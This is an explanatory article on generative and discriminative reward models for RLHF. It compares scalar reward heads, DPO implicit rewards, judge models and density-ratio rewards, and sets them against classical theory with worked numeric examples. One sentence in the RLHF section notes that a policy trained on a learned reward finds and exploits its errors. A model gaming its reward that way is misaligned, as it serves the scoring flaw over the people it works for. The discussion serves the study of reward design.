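# Generative and discriminative reward learning: how they differ and what happens as models grow

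## What do "generative" and "discriminative" mean for a reward model?

A reward model is a program, nearly always a neural network, that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number rating the answer. Developers of large language models use reward models to train for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or tact. They usually build a reward model from human comparisons, in which annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one.

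In statistics, a discriminative learner predicts the label (here, which answer won) from the input, without modeling how the inputs are distributed. A generative learner models the distribution of inputs within each class, one for preferred answers and another for rejected ones, and then uses Bayes' rule to get the label. The two differ in their final error and in how many examples they need to reach it. Recent papers on language models also use "generative reward model" to mean a language model that writes its verdict on an answer as text. Such a model is usually discriminative in the statistical sense.

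### From comparisons to a trained policy

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe its three stages for statisticians in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on answers that people wrote. They then ask people to pick the better of two answers, which is often easier than writing an ideal one, and fit a reward model to these comparisons. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model, now called the policy, so that its answers earn a higher reward.

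Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added a reminder to check recent sources. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer. The prompt, the two answers and the label make up one preference pair.

To turn such pairs into scores, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(x, a) for the score of answer a to prompt x. Then

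P(a beats b | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function.

Suppose a reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.2 and the Zuma answer −0.3 (the numbers are invented). The gap is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model puts the chance that an annotator picks Ramaphosa at 82%. Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over all pairs, with w for the winner and l for the loser:

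loss = −log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l))

For this pair the loss is −log 0.82, or 0.20. If the two scores were swapped, the model would give the annotator's choice a probability of 0.18, and the loss would be 1.70. Slightly raising the chosen response's score relative to the other lowers the loss at a rate of 0.82 per unit when the order is wrong and 0.18 per unit when it is right, so training adjusts the scores most for pairs that the model still misorders.

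The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 99.7 would give the same loss, and a score means nothing by itself. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. A preference loss is a training objective that depends only on the score difference within a pair. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning instead use a likelihood loss, which trains a model to give observed text a higher probability.

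The network that produces the score is typically the fine-tuned language model with a new last layer. A language model turns a text into a list of numbers called a hidden representation (4,096 numbers for LLaMA 7B), which it normally converts into probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word). In a scalar reward model, developers replace this conversion with a linear head, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers. In practice, they train the whole network, but if they trained only the head, the Bradley–Terry loss would amount to logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' representations.

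The policy, written π, then trains to maximise

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

over its own answers. Here π₀ is a reference model, normally the fine-tuned model from which the policy started. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate. The choice of reward model matters for safety because a policy that trains on a learned reward finds its errors: reinforcement learning makes any answer that the reward model overrates more common. Two designs that agree on ordinary answers can still err in different places, and so lead to different bad behaviour.

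### The classical distinction

In *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Ng and Jordan give the definitions that statisticians use. A generative classifier learns the joint probability of the inputs and the label, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of the label given the inputs. A discriminative classifier models that conditional probability directly, or learns a map from inputs to labels. They cite Vladimir Vapnik, who favored the direct approach because he thought one should not solve a more general problem as a step toward solving a specific one.

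Suppose annotators have marked 100 answers good and 100 bad, and the only feature is whether an answer cites a source. Sixty of the good answers and 20 of the bad ones cite a source. A generative learner estimates the rate of citing a source within each class, 0.6 for good answers and 0.2 for bad ones. Since the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives an answer with a source a probability of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75 of being good. A discriminative learner estimates that probability directly from the 80 answers with a source, 60 of which are good, and also gets 0.75.

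Suppose a second feature always accompanies the first, such as whether the answer contains a link. Naive Bayes, the simplest generative learner, sets its parameters to match the features within each class and assumes that those features are independent within the class. It multiplies odds of 3 to 1 from the source by odds of 3 to 1 from the link and gets 9 to 1, a probability of 0.90. Logistic regression, which Ng and Jordan pair with naive Bayes as its discriminative analogue, also produces a linear rule with a weight for each feature. But it picks the weights to match the labels, so it shares the evidence between the two features and stays at 0.75. A generative learner that modelled the dependence between source and link would also get 0.75.

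In exchange, the generative learner can produce artificial examples of either class and learn from unlabelled answers, which still carry information about the distribution of answers. Bishop and Lasserre (2007) show in *Generative or Discriminative?* that unlabelled examples drop out of a purely discriminative objective.

With preference data, the input is a prompt with two answers and the label is which answer won. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) give both objectives for this case in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* Their generative objective maximises the probability of the whole triple of prompt, winner and loser. Their discriminative objective is the Bradley–Terry loss, which models only which one won, given the prompt and both answers.

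### Three choices behind one word

Recent papers instead classify reward models by their output. *RRC* (2026), which builds rewards for reinforcement learning from rankings, divides the mainstream designs into discriminative models that output a scalar and generative models that produce their signal in natural language. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes models with a linear head from those that use next-token output, which may be a critique or just a token's probability. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a generative model produces an explicit critique, and a discriminative one maps its input to a scalar without generating anything else. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) adds implicit rewards as a third class. These definitions do not always agree. For example,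 a model that returns only the probability of the token "Yes" is generative if the test is next-token output, but hard to classify if the test is a written critique.

A developer building a reward model makes three separate decisions. The first is whether to model the answers, with one distribution for preferred answers and another for rejected ones, or only the label. The second is whether the loss rewards the model for giving high probability to observed answers or only for getting their order right. The third is how to get a number out of the trained network (the read-out), which can come from a linear head, the log-probability of the answer, or a verdict in words. The classical distinction between "generative" and "discriminative" is about the first two decisions, while current usage is mostly about the read-out.

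| Design | What it models | Loss | Read-out | Classical sense | Usual name in recent papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density-ratio reward | Preferred answers and rejected answers, one distribution each | Likelihood loss on each set | log p₊(y) − log p₋(y) | Generative | Density ratio |
| Scalar reward model | The label | Preference loss | Linear head | Discriminative | Discriminative or explicit |
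| Implicit reward model | The label, by way of a distribution over answers | Preference loss | β log (π(y) / π₀(y)) | Discriminative loss, generative parameters | Implicit |
| Judge model | The label, given the answer or answers | Log-loss on the verdict | Written verdict or the probability of a verdict token | Discriminative | Generative |

The density-ratio reward is the least familiar of the four. In its simplest form, a developer fine-tunes one copy of a language model, p₊, on preferred answers and another copy, p₋, on rejected answers. The reward for an answer is its log-probability under p₊ minus its log-probability under p₋. An answer that is four times as probable under p₊ as under p₋ gets a reward of log 4, or about 1.39.

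The table lists common combinations, but others exist, so you can't tell how a method learns just from knowing that it uses the density ratio. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, describe an earlier method, direct density ratio optimisation, whose target is generative because the policy should equal the distribution of preferred answers. But with a standard choice of divergence, its loss reduces to logistic regression between preferred and rejected answers, which is a discriminative way of fitting.

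### Why a judge model is discriminative

Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, train a judge model that sees both answers at once. An instruction c tells it to return "A" if the first answer is better and "B" if the second is. When the first answer, a, is the preferred one, the loss is

loss = −log π(A | c, x, a, b)

The model is given everything to the right of the bar. It is trained to generate only the label, not to assign a high probability to the answers a and b. It therefore learns the probability of a label given an input, which makes it a discriminative learner by the textbook definition, even though the label is a token.

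The loss resembles the Bradley–Terry loss even more closely when written in terms of logits, the raw numbers a language model computes for every token before converting them to probabilities. If "A" and "B" are the only candidates, with logits Z(A) and Z(B), the probability of "A" is σ(Z(A) − Z(B)), and the loss becomes −log σ(Z(A) − Z(B)). This is the Bradley–Terry loss with logits in place of scores. Wang and colleagues derive this result with an extra regularisation term because they use label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability onto the wrong token. They present it as a link between generative and discriminative training, although in classical terms the two were already close, since both losses fit the label.

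A scalar reward model still differs from a pairwise judge in that it scores each answer separately, so if it ranks a above b and b above c, it always ranks a above c. Both of the judge's logits depend on both answers and their order, so its rankings may not be consistent in this way. The judge also doesn't give a score for a single answer. Wang and colleagues get one by generating a reference answer, running the judge on the pair in both orders, and averaging the two probabilities that the answer being scored wins. If these are 0.8 and 0.7, the reward is 0.75.

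A judge can also assess one answer at a time. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) fine-tune a language model on the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and use the probability of "Yes" as the reward. They contrast this with a discriminative verifier, which applies the logistic function to the logit of one special token. When the generative verifier writes no reasoning, the two are similar and differ mainly in which output is trained to predict the label.

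The other version writes out a check of the solution before the final "Yes" or "No". This changes more in practice, since the model can use more computation on a hard case, but the method is still discriminative in the classical sense. It samples several checks and averages the probability of "Yes" over them, which estimates the probability of "Yes" given the problem and the solution. The checks are intermediate steps between input and label, and they do not describe how correct or incorrect solutions are produced.

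Some judge models do have a classically generative component in another part of their training. Zhang and colleagues add a likelihood loss on correct solutions. Wang and colleagues first train the model to write pairs of answers without preference labels, which lets it use data that a purely discriminative learner ignores. Neither addition is enough to apply Bayes' rule, so the verdict still comes from the conditional part. A model of correct solutions supplies only one of the two distributions that the rule needs, and a model of unlabelled pairs does not identify which answers belong to which class.

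### The implicit reward model, a mixed case

An implicit reward model has no separate scoring network. Rafailov and colleagues derive it from the penalised objective that the policy maximises in the last stage of RLHF. For any reward r, the best possible policy π* has a closed form:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy thus takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards answers with a high reward. Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers that makes the probabilities add up to one, and it is far too expensive to compute. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

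r(x, y) = β log (π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one answer's reward from the other's. Rafailov and colleagues put the policy under training, π, in the place of π* and minimise

loss = −log σ( β log (π(w | x) / π₀(w | x)) − β log (π(l | x) / π₀(l | x)) )

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model or a reinforcement-learning stage. The resulting policy is also a reward model, whose reward for an answer is β log (π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)).

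Let β be 0.1. Suppose training raises the winner's log-probability from −50 under the reference model to −45 and lowers the loser's from −40 to −50. The implicit rewards are 0.5 and −1.0, the gap is 1.5, and the loss is 0.20, the same as for the scalar model in the South African example.

The parameters behind these numbers are generative because they define a full distribution over answers, which can be sampled. The loss is discriminative because it depends only on the gap between the two rewards. If the log-probabilities of both answers fell by a further 20, the rewards would be −1.5 and −3.0 and the loss would not change, whereas a likelihood loss on the winner would rise from 45 to 65.

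In *Discriminative models, not discriminative training*, Minka (2005) considers a generative family of models trained only to predict labels from inputs. Minka argues that this is a different model, with a second, independent set of parameters for the inputs that doesn't affect the predictions, and that it should be called discriminative. By that reasoning, an implicit reward model is discriminative, even though it can write answers.

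DPO is discriminative, although its reward formula looks much like a density-ratio reward, as Pukdee and colleagues also note. The two would be the same if β were 1, π were the distribution of preferred answers and π₀ were the distribution of rejected ones. But in the standard set-up, both preferred and rejected answers come from the reference model, and the DPO loss does not fit π to the preferred answers as a likelihood loss would.

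The implicit reward model is closer to the scalar reward model. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, point out that the two can share the same data, loss and starting language model, and differ only in how they compute the reward. The scalar model applies its head to the hidden representation of the prompt and answer together, while the implicit model adds up the log-probabilities of the specific tokens in the answer.

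## What does classical theory say about the two kinds of learner?

Classical theory uses "generative" and "discriminative" in their statistical sense, and compares the two kinds of learner by how they use data, not by their output format.

A learner's asymptotic error is the error it approaches with unlimited data, and its sample complexity is the number of examples it needs to come close to that error. Both depend on whether the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. The theory assumes that test examples come from the same source as the training examples, which stops being true once a policy optimises against a reward model.

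### One cue, recorded three times

Suppose good and bad answers are equally common and two cues help tell them apart. A quality cue, say a correct final figure, appears in 70% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. Its presence adds log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 to the log-odds that an answer is good, and its absence subtracts the same amount. A style cue, heavy formatting, appears in 60% of good answers and 40% of bad ones, so its presence adds log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 and its absence subtracts 0.41. The two cues are independent within each class. But the dataset records formatting three times, as headings, bullet points and bold type, which always occur together.

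An answer with the quality cue and no formatting has true log-odds of 0.85 − 0.41 = 0.44, so the chance that it is good is 0.61. Naive Bayes counts the missing formatting as three independent pieces of evidence, which gives log-odds of 0.85 − 1.22 = −0.37 and a chance of 0.41. Logistic regression splits the weight of that evidence among the three formatting columns and gets 0.61.

In the earlier example with a source and a link, double counting made naive Bayes too confident but did not change its decisions. Here triple counting reverses some of them. With unlimited data, naive Bayes calls every formatted answer good and every unformatted answer bad, regardless of the quality cue, and is wrong 40% of the time. Logistic regression follows the quality cue and is wrong 30% of the time. If the dataset had recorded formatting only twice, naive Bayes would have put the chance at 0.51 and made the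 same decisions as logistic regression. Growing misspecification can thus distort a learner's probabilities without affecting its accuracy at first, then suddenly make it much less accurate.

### Two ways to fit one model

Ng and Jordan's 2001 paper is the standard reference for this trade-off. Ng and Jordan compare two ways of fitting the same parametric family of distributions over inputs and labels. They fit it once to model the inputs and labels jointly, and once to predict the labels from the inputs, either by maximising the labels' probability given the inputs or by minimising the number of training mistakes. The two fitted models form a generative–discriminative pair.

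Naive Bayes and logistic regression form such a pair because they produce the same kind of rule. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds under naive Bayes are a sum with one term per feature. A yes/no feature can take only two values, so its term is a constant plus a weight times the feature. Mitchell (2017), in *Generative and Discriminative Classifiers*, works out the continuous case. If each feature has a Gaussian distribution within each class, with a variance σᵢ² that is the same in both classes, the squared terms cancel and leave

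log-odds that x is good = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ, with wᵢ = (mean of xᵢ in good answers − mean of xᵢ in bad answers) / σᵢ²

Naive Bayes estimates the means and variances and puts them into this formula, while logistic regression fits the weights directly. *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) accordingly describes both as linear classifiers.

The independence assumption makes generative learning manageable. With 30 yes/no features and two classes, the learner has to estimate only 60 probabilities, one for each feature in each class, instead of about 2.1 billion, one for every combination of features in each class.

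### Which one ends up with the lower error?

With unlimited data, naive Bayes converges to a linear rule, and a discriminative learner that minimises mistakes converges to the linear rule that makes the fewest. Since naive Bayes's rule is one of the candidates, the discriminative learner's asymptotic error can't be higher. The same argument applies to other generative–discriminative pairs, under a technical condition that most classifiers meet. The two errors are equal when naive Bayes's independence assumption is true, or when it is false but harmless, as when formatting is recorded twice.

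This proof assumes a learner that minimises mistakes directly. That is computationally hard, so ordinary logistic regression minimises log-loss instead, and the rule with the lowest log-loss need not make the fewest mistakes. Ng and Jordan acknowledge the difference but largely set it aside. It matters for reward models because the Bradley–Terry loss is also a log-loss.

### Why naive Bayes can need so few examples

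A linear rule over n features can reproduce almost any labelling of about n examples, even a random one, so a good fit to that few examples is weak evidence about new data. Ng and Jordan use a standard bound from Vapnik's learning theory to show that after N examples, the discriminative learner's error exceeds its asymptotic error by at most on the order of √((n/N) · log(N/n)). To keep that excess below a fixed level, it is enough for N to grow in proportion to n, and in the worst case it is also necessary.

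Naive Bayes can need fewer examples than logistic regression, even though it has about as many parameters, because it estimates each parameter separately as a simple rate or average. The chance that an estimated rate is off by more than ε falls exponentially with the number of examples. With 2n rates to estimate, the chance that at least one is off by that much is at most 2n times as large, and a modest number of extra examples cancels that factor.

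By this argument, about 335 answers per class are enough for a 95% chance that every rate is within 0.1 of its true value when there are 10 features. The number grows with log n, to about 565 with 1,000 features and 910 with a million.

Accurate parameters don't guarantee accurate decisions, because the errors can add up. If each of the n terms in the log-odds is off by up to τ, the sum can be off by up to τn. That changes a decision only when the log-odds were within τn of zero to begin with. Ng and Jordan therefore define G(τ) as the share of examples that naive Bayes would classify correctly with unlimited data, but only with log-odds that close to zero. Their main theorem says that, with high probability,

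error after N examples ≤ asymptotic error + G(τ), where τ is of the order √(log n / N)

It requires that neither class is very rare and that no feature is almost always present or almost always absent within a class. For continuous features, the variance must not be too small.

The argument now depends on how often the log-odds fall near zero. If a fixed fraction of the features differ between the classes by at least some fixed amount, the average log-odds grow in proportion to the number of features, n, and the typical example moves away from zero. Many examples can still fall near zero if the log-odds vary too much around that average. When the features are independent within each class, the spread grows only like √n, and the share of examples near zero shrinks exponentially as n rises. But the spread can grow as fast as the average if the features are near copies of one another, in which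 case a fixed share of examples can stay near zero even as n grows.

A corollary shows that, with n features and a tolerated excess error of ε₀, on the order of log n examples are enough if G(τ) is at most ε₀/2 plus a term that does not depend on n and vanishes as τ goes to zero. In practice, this calls for many features that each carry some information and don't all move together. LLaMA 7B's hidden representation has 4,096 features, so log n is only about 8, but whether those features meet the condition is an empirical question. How noticeable the difference between the two learners is also depends on constants that the theory leaves open.

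### How often do the curves cross?

These results predict that, as the training set grows, naive Bayes will improve quickly and level off, while logistic regression will start with higher error, improve for longer and end with lower error. Ng and Jordan call this two regimes of performance, and they tested for it on 15 datasets from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection of benchmark problems. Eight datasets had continuous features and seven had discrete ones, and each curve averaged 1,000 random splits into training and test data. They judged that the predictions held "surprisingly well", except in a few cases, mainly small datasets, where logistic regression never caught up.

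In *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, Xue and Titterington (2008) count six such cases among the 15 datasets, two of the eight continuous ones and four of the seven discrete ones. The other nine behaved as predicted. When Xue and Titterington repeated the experiments, they saw the two regimes in 11 datasets, all eight continuous and three discrete. For some datasets they first dropped uninformative features, which they say brought the results closer to the prediction. The four datasets without a crossing had between 24 and 277 usable examples. Ng and Jordan's explanation, that the training sets could not grow large enough, is plausible for these four, but such small datasets can't confirm it.

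Xue and Titterington object more strongly to pairing naive Bayes with logistic regression. Only naive Bayes assumes independent features, so comparing them tests that assumption along with the generative method. They therefore added linear discriminant analysis with a full covariance matrix, a generative method that assumes Gaussian features but estimates how they vary together. On the eight continuous datasets, it did better than logistic regression with few training examples and about as well with many. It did worse than its naive version, which ignores the covariances, on small training sets and better on large ones. The independence assumption thus seems to explain most of naive Bayes's good performance on small training sets and most of its poor performance on large ones, and a generative learner doesn't have to make that assumption.

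### When the generative model is correct

Bradley Efron analysed the full-covariance method in 1975. Lee and Wang's *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?* restates his comparison of discriminant analysis with logistic regression. Efron assumed that the inputs in each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that both classes have the same covariance matrix. Under these assumptions, both methods approach the lowest error that any classifier can reach, and differ only in how quickly they get there.

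Efron measured this by relative efficiency. For each method, take the expected error in excess of the lowest possible, and divide the figure for discriminant analysis by the figure for logistic regression as N grows. Both excesses shrink like 1/N, so an efficiency of 0.5 means that logistic regression needs twice as many examples for the same result. Efron found that it was typically between one half and two thirds as efficient. His figures for two equally common classes, as Lee and Wang give them, depend heavily on how far apart the classes are:

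| Distance between class means, in standard deviations | Lowest possible error | Efficiency of logistic regression | Examples it needs for each one that discriminant analysis needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 0.995 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 15.9% | 0.899 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 6.7% | 0.641 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.343 | 2.92 |

When the classes overlap a lot, the generative method has almost no advantage over logistic regression. Human preference data often overlap like this because annotators disagree about many pairs. The advantage grows as the classes separate because logistic regression learns mostly from examples near the boundary. An example it already classifies with near certainty hardly changes its weights, whereas discriminant analysis uses every example to estimate the class means.

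Even a factor of three is far from the difference between n and log n. Ng and Jordan explain why Efron's result looks so much weaker than theirs. Efron's generative method needs on the order of n examples as well, because with fewer than about n, the estimated covariance matrix is singular and can't be inverted to compute the weights. He also considered only the case where the Gaussian assumption is true, in which the generative method loses no accuracy in the long run.

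Xue and Titterington simulated 16 datasets with two features each, drawn from Gaussian distributions and three kinds of non-Gaussian ones. When the data matched a generative method's assumptions, that method did best at every training size they tried. When the data badly violated the assumptions, logistic regression generally did better, and they found no convincing evidence that the generative methods learned faster. They conclude that the two regimes "may not be so reliable", and that the choice should depend on whether one is more confident in a model of the inputs and labels together or in a model of the labels alone.

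With only two features, these simulations can't test the contrast between n and log n. They are better evidence about the crossing, which seems to happen only when the generative model is wrong, but not too wrong. When the independence assumption holds, naive Bayes has no reason to fall behind logistic regression at any sample size. A common reading of Ng and Jordan, for example in *Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025), leaves out this case and takes the result to mean that naive Bayes should beat logistic regression only on small samples.

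### What a wrong model costs

A more general account comes from Liang and Jordan (2008), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of Generative, Discriminative, and Pseudolikelihood Estimators*. They measure error by log-loss and fit one family of models with different objectives. They then split the amount by which a learner falls short of the best possible predictor:

total error = estimation error + approximation error

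The approximation error is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and the estimation error is the part that comes from having only N examples. In the formatting example, if we count mistakes instead of measuring log-loss, naive Bayes has an approximation error of 10 percentage points and logistic regression has none.

If the model is correct, both kinds of learner have zero approximation error, and the generative one has lower estimation error. In Liang and Jordan's smallest example, the input x and the label y are both binary, and their true values are fair coin flips. The model has one parameter for the combination x = 0, y = 1 and another for x = 1, y = 1, and it treats the two combinations with y = 0 as equally probable. For large N, the average estimation error is (3/4)/N for the generative estimator and 1/N for the discriminative one, so the discriminative estimator needs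 a third more data to reach the same error.

The constraint on the y = 0 cases produces this advantage. The model ties the frequency of each input to the same parameters that predict the label, so counting how often x = 1 occurs helps estimate those parameters. Only the generative estimator uses that count. If every combination of x and y had a free parameter, both estimators would compute how often y = 1 for each value of x, and they would perform identically. Modelling the inputs helps only when the model makes a restrictive and correct assumption about how they relate to the label.

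If the model is wrong, the discriminative estimator has both lower approximation error and lower estimation error. Its approximation error is lower because it minimizes log-loss on the labels, which is also the test loss. The difference in estimation error comes from the shape of the test loss around the parameters each estimator would reach with unlimited data. With N examples, either estimator's parameters are off from those by roughly 1/√N. For the discriminative estimator, those parameters are at the minimum of the test loss, where the curve is flat, so an error of size s raises the loss by about s², or 1/N. For the generative estimator, they are the parameters that best describe inputs and labels together. These generally lie on a slope of the test loss, where an error of size s changes the loss by about s, or 1/√N.

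With 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants, the two rates give 0.0001 and 0.01. Where the loss slopes, an estimation error can lower the loss as well as raise it, so the slower rate mostly describes how much results vary from one training set to the next. Liang and Jordan confirmed both rates by simulation on a small network of four yes/no variables, from which they could deliberately omit a real interaction.

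Liang and Jordan expect that with a very minor misspecification the generative estimator would still do better at moderate sample sizes. An analysis of the limit magnifies even a small error in the model, so they warn against concluding that the discriminative learner always wins just because no model of text is exactly right. Suppose, in the coin-flip example, that a slight misspecification adds 0.00001 (an invented number) to the generative estimator's loss and changes nothing else. The generative estimator then stays ahead until N reaches 25,000, so a developer with 10,000 examples would be right to choose it even though it loses with infinitely many.

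Their experiment on language shows both outcomes. The task was to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech, using 38,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* for training. The model was close to a hidden Markov model, in which each tag depends only on the previous tag and each word only on its own tag. English violates these assumptions, and the discriminative version tagged 95.6% of test words correctly, against 93.5% for the generative one. Liang and Jordan then used the fitted generative model to produce artificial sentences, so that the model's assumptions were correct for the new data. The generative version did better on these sentences, with 89.8% against 87.9%.

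The reversal fits the theory, but the artificial training set had only 1,000 sentences, so part of the generative version's advantage may come from the smaller sample.

Misspecification can make a generative learner fail, not just learn more slowly. *Discriminative Learning can Succeed where Generative Learning Fails* (Long, Servedio and Simon, 2007) constructs a problem that a discriminative algorithm can solve but no generative algorithm can, if "generative" means fitting a separate probability model to each class and comparing the two. The simplest form of density-ratio reward works this way.

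The log n result isn't guaranteed to hold for such a reward either. Liang and Jordan observe that Ng and Jordan's proof depends on naive Bayes splitting into many small estimation problems, each with an exact solution, and that this property isn't what makes a learner generative. A language model doesn't split this way, because it uses the same weights to predict every token. Liang and Jordan would still expect generative models of this kind to have an advantage when they are well specified, but the theory doesn't imply that the advantage is exponential.

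### Classifiers on pretrained features

The early datasets had at most a few dozen hand-picked features, whereas a reward model's linear head works on features that a large network has learned. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, bring the theory closer to this situation. They partly close the gap that Ng and Jordan left by proving that the contrast between n and log n still holds with more than two classes, and when logistic regression minimises log-loss, as it does in practice. They assume that some linear rule on the features comes close to the lowest log-loss that any rule could reach. They can't check this directly, but earlier theoretical work on pretrained networks makes it plausible.

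Zheng and colleagues then took seven pretrained vision models, froze their weights, and trained only a linear classifier on each, once with naive Bayes and once with logistic regression. The classifiers sorted images from two standard datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, into 10 and 100 categories respectively. Naive Bayes approached its own asymptotic error faster in all 14 combinations of model and dataset, but it had the lower error on small training sets in only about half of them. A learner that converges quickly can still have the higher error, even on small training sets, if its asymptotic error is high.

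The crossing appeared mostly with networks trained on labelled or captioned images, and less often with those trained on images alone. Zheng and colleagues conjecture that labels produce features that vary more within each class and differ more between classes, both of which speed up naive Bayes in their theory. Their measurements only partly support this. The two networks whose features varied most within classes had trained on images alone, and one of the label-trained networks had nearly the smallest differences between classes.

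This set-up is close to a scalar reward model in which only the linear head learns. A naive Bayes head would be generative in the classical sense, although it would model the network's features rather than the text of the answers. Zheng and colleagues' results are a reason to try a naive Bayes head if a developer has few comparisons and lacks the resources to retrain the network. But most developers train the whole network, which changes the features along with the head. The number of features no longer measures how much the learner has to estimate, so comparing the two kinds of learner requires experiments on neural networks.

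## What is the generative counterpart of learning a reward from comparisons?

The Bradley–Terry model has a generative counterpart in the classical sense, just as logistic regression has naive Bayes. This counterpart models winning answers with one distribution and losing answers with another, and it scores an answer using the density-ratio reward.

### Deriving the pair

Suppose that, for each prompt x, the winner comes from a distribution p₊ and the loser comes independently from another distribution, p₋. Now take two answers, a and b, without the label. The probability that a appears as the winner and b as the loser is p₊(a) · p₋(b), and the probability of the reverse is p₊(b) · p₋(a). By Bayes' rule,

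P(a beats b | x) = p₊(a) p₋(b) / (p₊(a) p₋(b) + p₊(b) p₋(a))

Dividing the top and bottom by p₊(a) p₋(b), and writing s(y) for log(p₊(y) / p₋(y)), turns this into

P(a beats b | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(a) − s(b)))) = σ(s(a) − s(b))

This is the Bradley–Terry model with the density-ratio reward as its score, s. A developer can learn s generatively by fitting p₊ to the winners and p₋ to the losers with a likelihood loss, then subtracting log p₋ from log p₊. They can also learn it discriminatively by fitting s directly with the Bradley–Terry loss, without modelling the text of the answers.

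The two routes agree in a small example. Suppose a cue, such as a correct final figure, appears in 70% of winners and 30% of losers, and nothing else distinguishes them. The generative learner gives an answer with the cue a score of log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 and an answer without it log(0.3/0.7) = −0.85. The gap is 1.69, and σ(1.69) is 0.845, so an answer with the cue beats one without it 84.5% of the time.

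The discriminative learner is trained on pairs. Out of 100 pairs, an average of 49 have the cue only in the winner (0.7 × 0.7) and 9 only in the loser (0.3 × 0.3). The other 42 have it in both answers or in neither, so the two answers score the same and the pair adds only a constant to the Bradley–Terry loss. The answer with the cue wins 49 of the remaining 58 pairs, and 49/58 is also 0.845.

The two learners still differ in how well they use a limited dataset. The generative learner counts the cue in every winner and every loser, including the 42 pairs that the Bradley–Terry loss can't use. For a large number of pairs N, the variance of its estimated gap is about 9.5/N, against 13.2/N for the Bradley–Terry learner, which therefore needs 38% more pairs for the same precision. This advantage comes entirely from assuming that winners and losers are independent. A generative learner that allowed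 any kind of dependence between them would reach exactly the Bradley–Terry estimate. The same was true in Liang and Jordan's coin-flip example.

### When winners and losers depend on each other

Suppose instead that someone produces each loser by editing the winner, so the two answers often both have the cue or both lack it. Out of 100 pairs, 42 have the cue only in the winner, 2 only in the loser, 28 in both and 28 in neither. The cue still appears in 70% of winners and 30% of losers, so the generative learner still estimates that an answer with the cue has an 84.5% chance of beating one without it. But the answer with the cue wins 42 of the 44 pairs in which only one answer has it, or 95.5%, and the Bradley–Terry learner estimates this rate correctly.

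Pukdee and colleagues show that if winners and losers are independent given the prompt, the preferences always have the Bradley–Terry form. When preferences have that form, the winners and losers in the data may still depend on each other, but some independent pair of distributions would produce the same preferences. In the editing example, one such pair has the cue in about 82% of winners and 18% of losers. A Bradley–Terry score is therefore always a log density ratio, though not necessarily of the distributions that produced the data. The Bradley–Terry learner assumes less than its generative counterpart, just as logistic regression assumes less than naive Bayes.

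With a single yes/no cue, the Bradley–Terry form always holds. For richer answers, Pukdee and colleagues treat editing as a warning sign that it may not hold. They also point out that developers can make winners and losers independent by generating good and bad answers with separate models.

Preferences are usually collected by having one policy write both answers and an annotator pick the better one. The winning and losing answers are then not independent, because a mediocre answer tends to win when its rival is bad and lose when its rival is good. Suppose half of the policy's answers have the cue, and annotators prefer an answer with the cue to one without it 84.5% of the time. The cue then appears in 67.2% of winners and 32.8% of losers, and the preference estimated from the density ratio is only 80.8%.

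| How the pairs arise | Winners with the cue | Losers with the cue | True preference for the cue | Bradley–Terry loss | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner and loser drawn independently | 70% | 30% | 84.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Loser edited from the winner | 70% | 30% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 84.5% |
| One policy writes both, annotator picks | 67.2% | 32.8% | 84.5% | 84.5% | 80.8% |

When one policy writes both answers, the log of the density ratio is the log-odds that an answer beats a random answer from the same policy. This is because an answer's frequency among winners is proportional to how often the policy writes it times its chance of winning, and its frequency among losers is proportional to how often the policy writes it times its chance of losing, so the policy's own frequency cancels in the ratio. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, a higher score always means a higher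 chance of winning, so the two rewards rank the answers to a prompt in the same order and differ only in the gaps between them.

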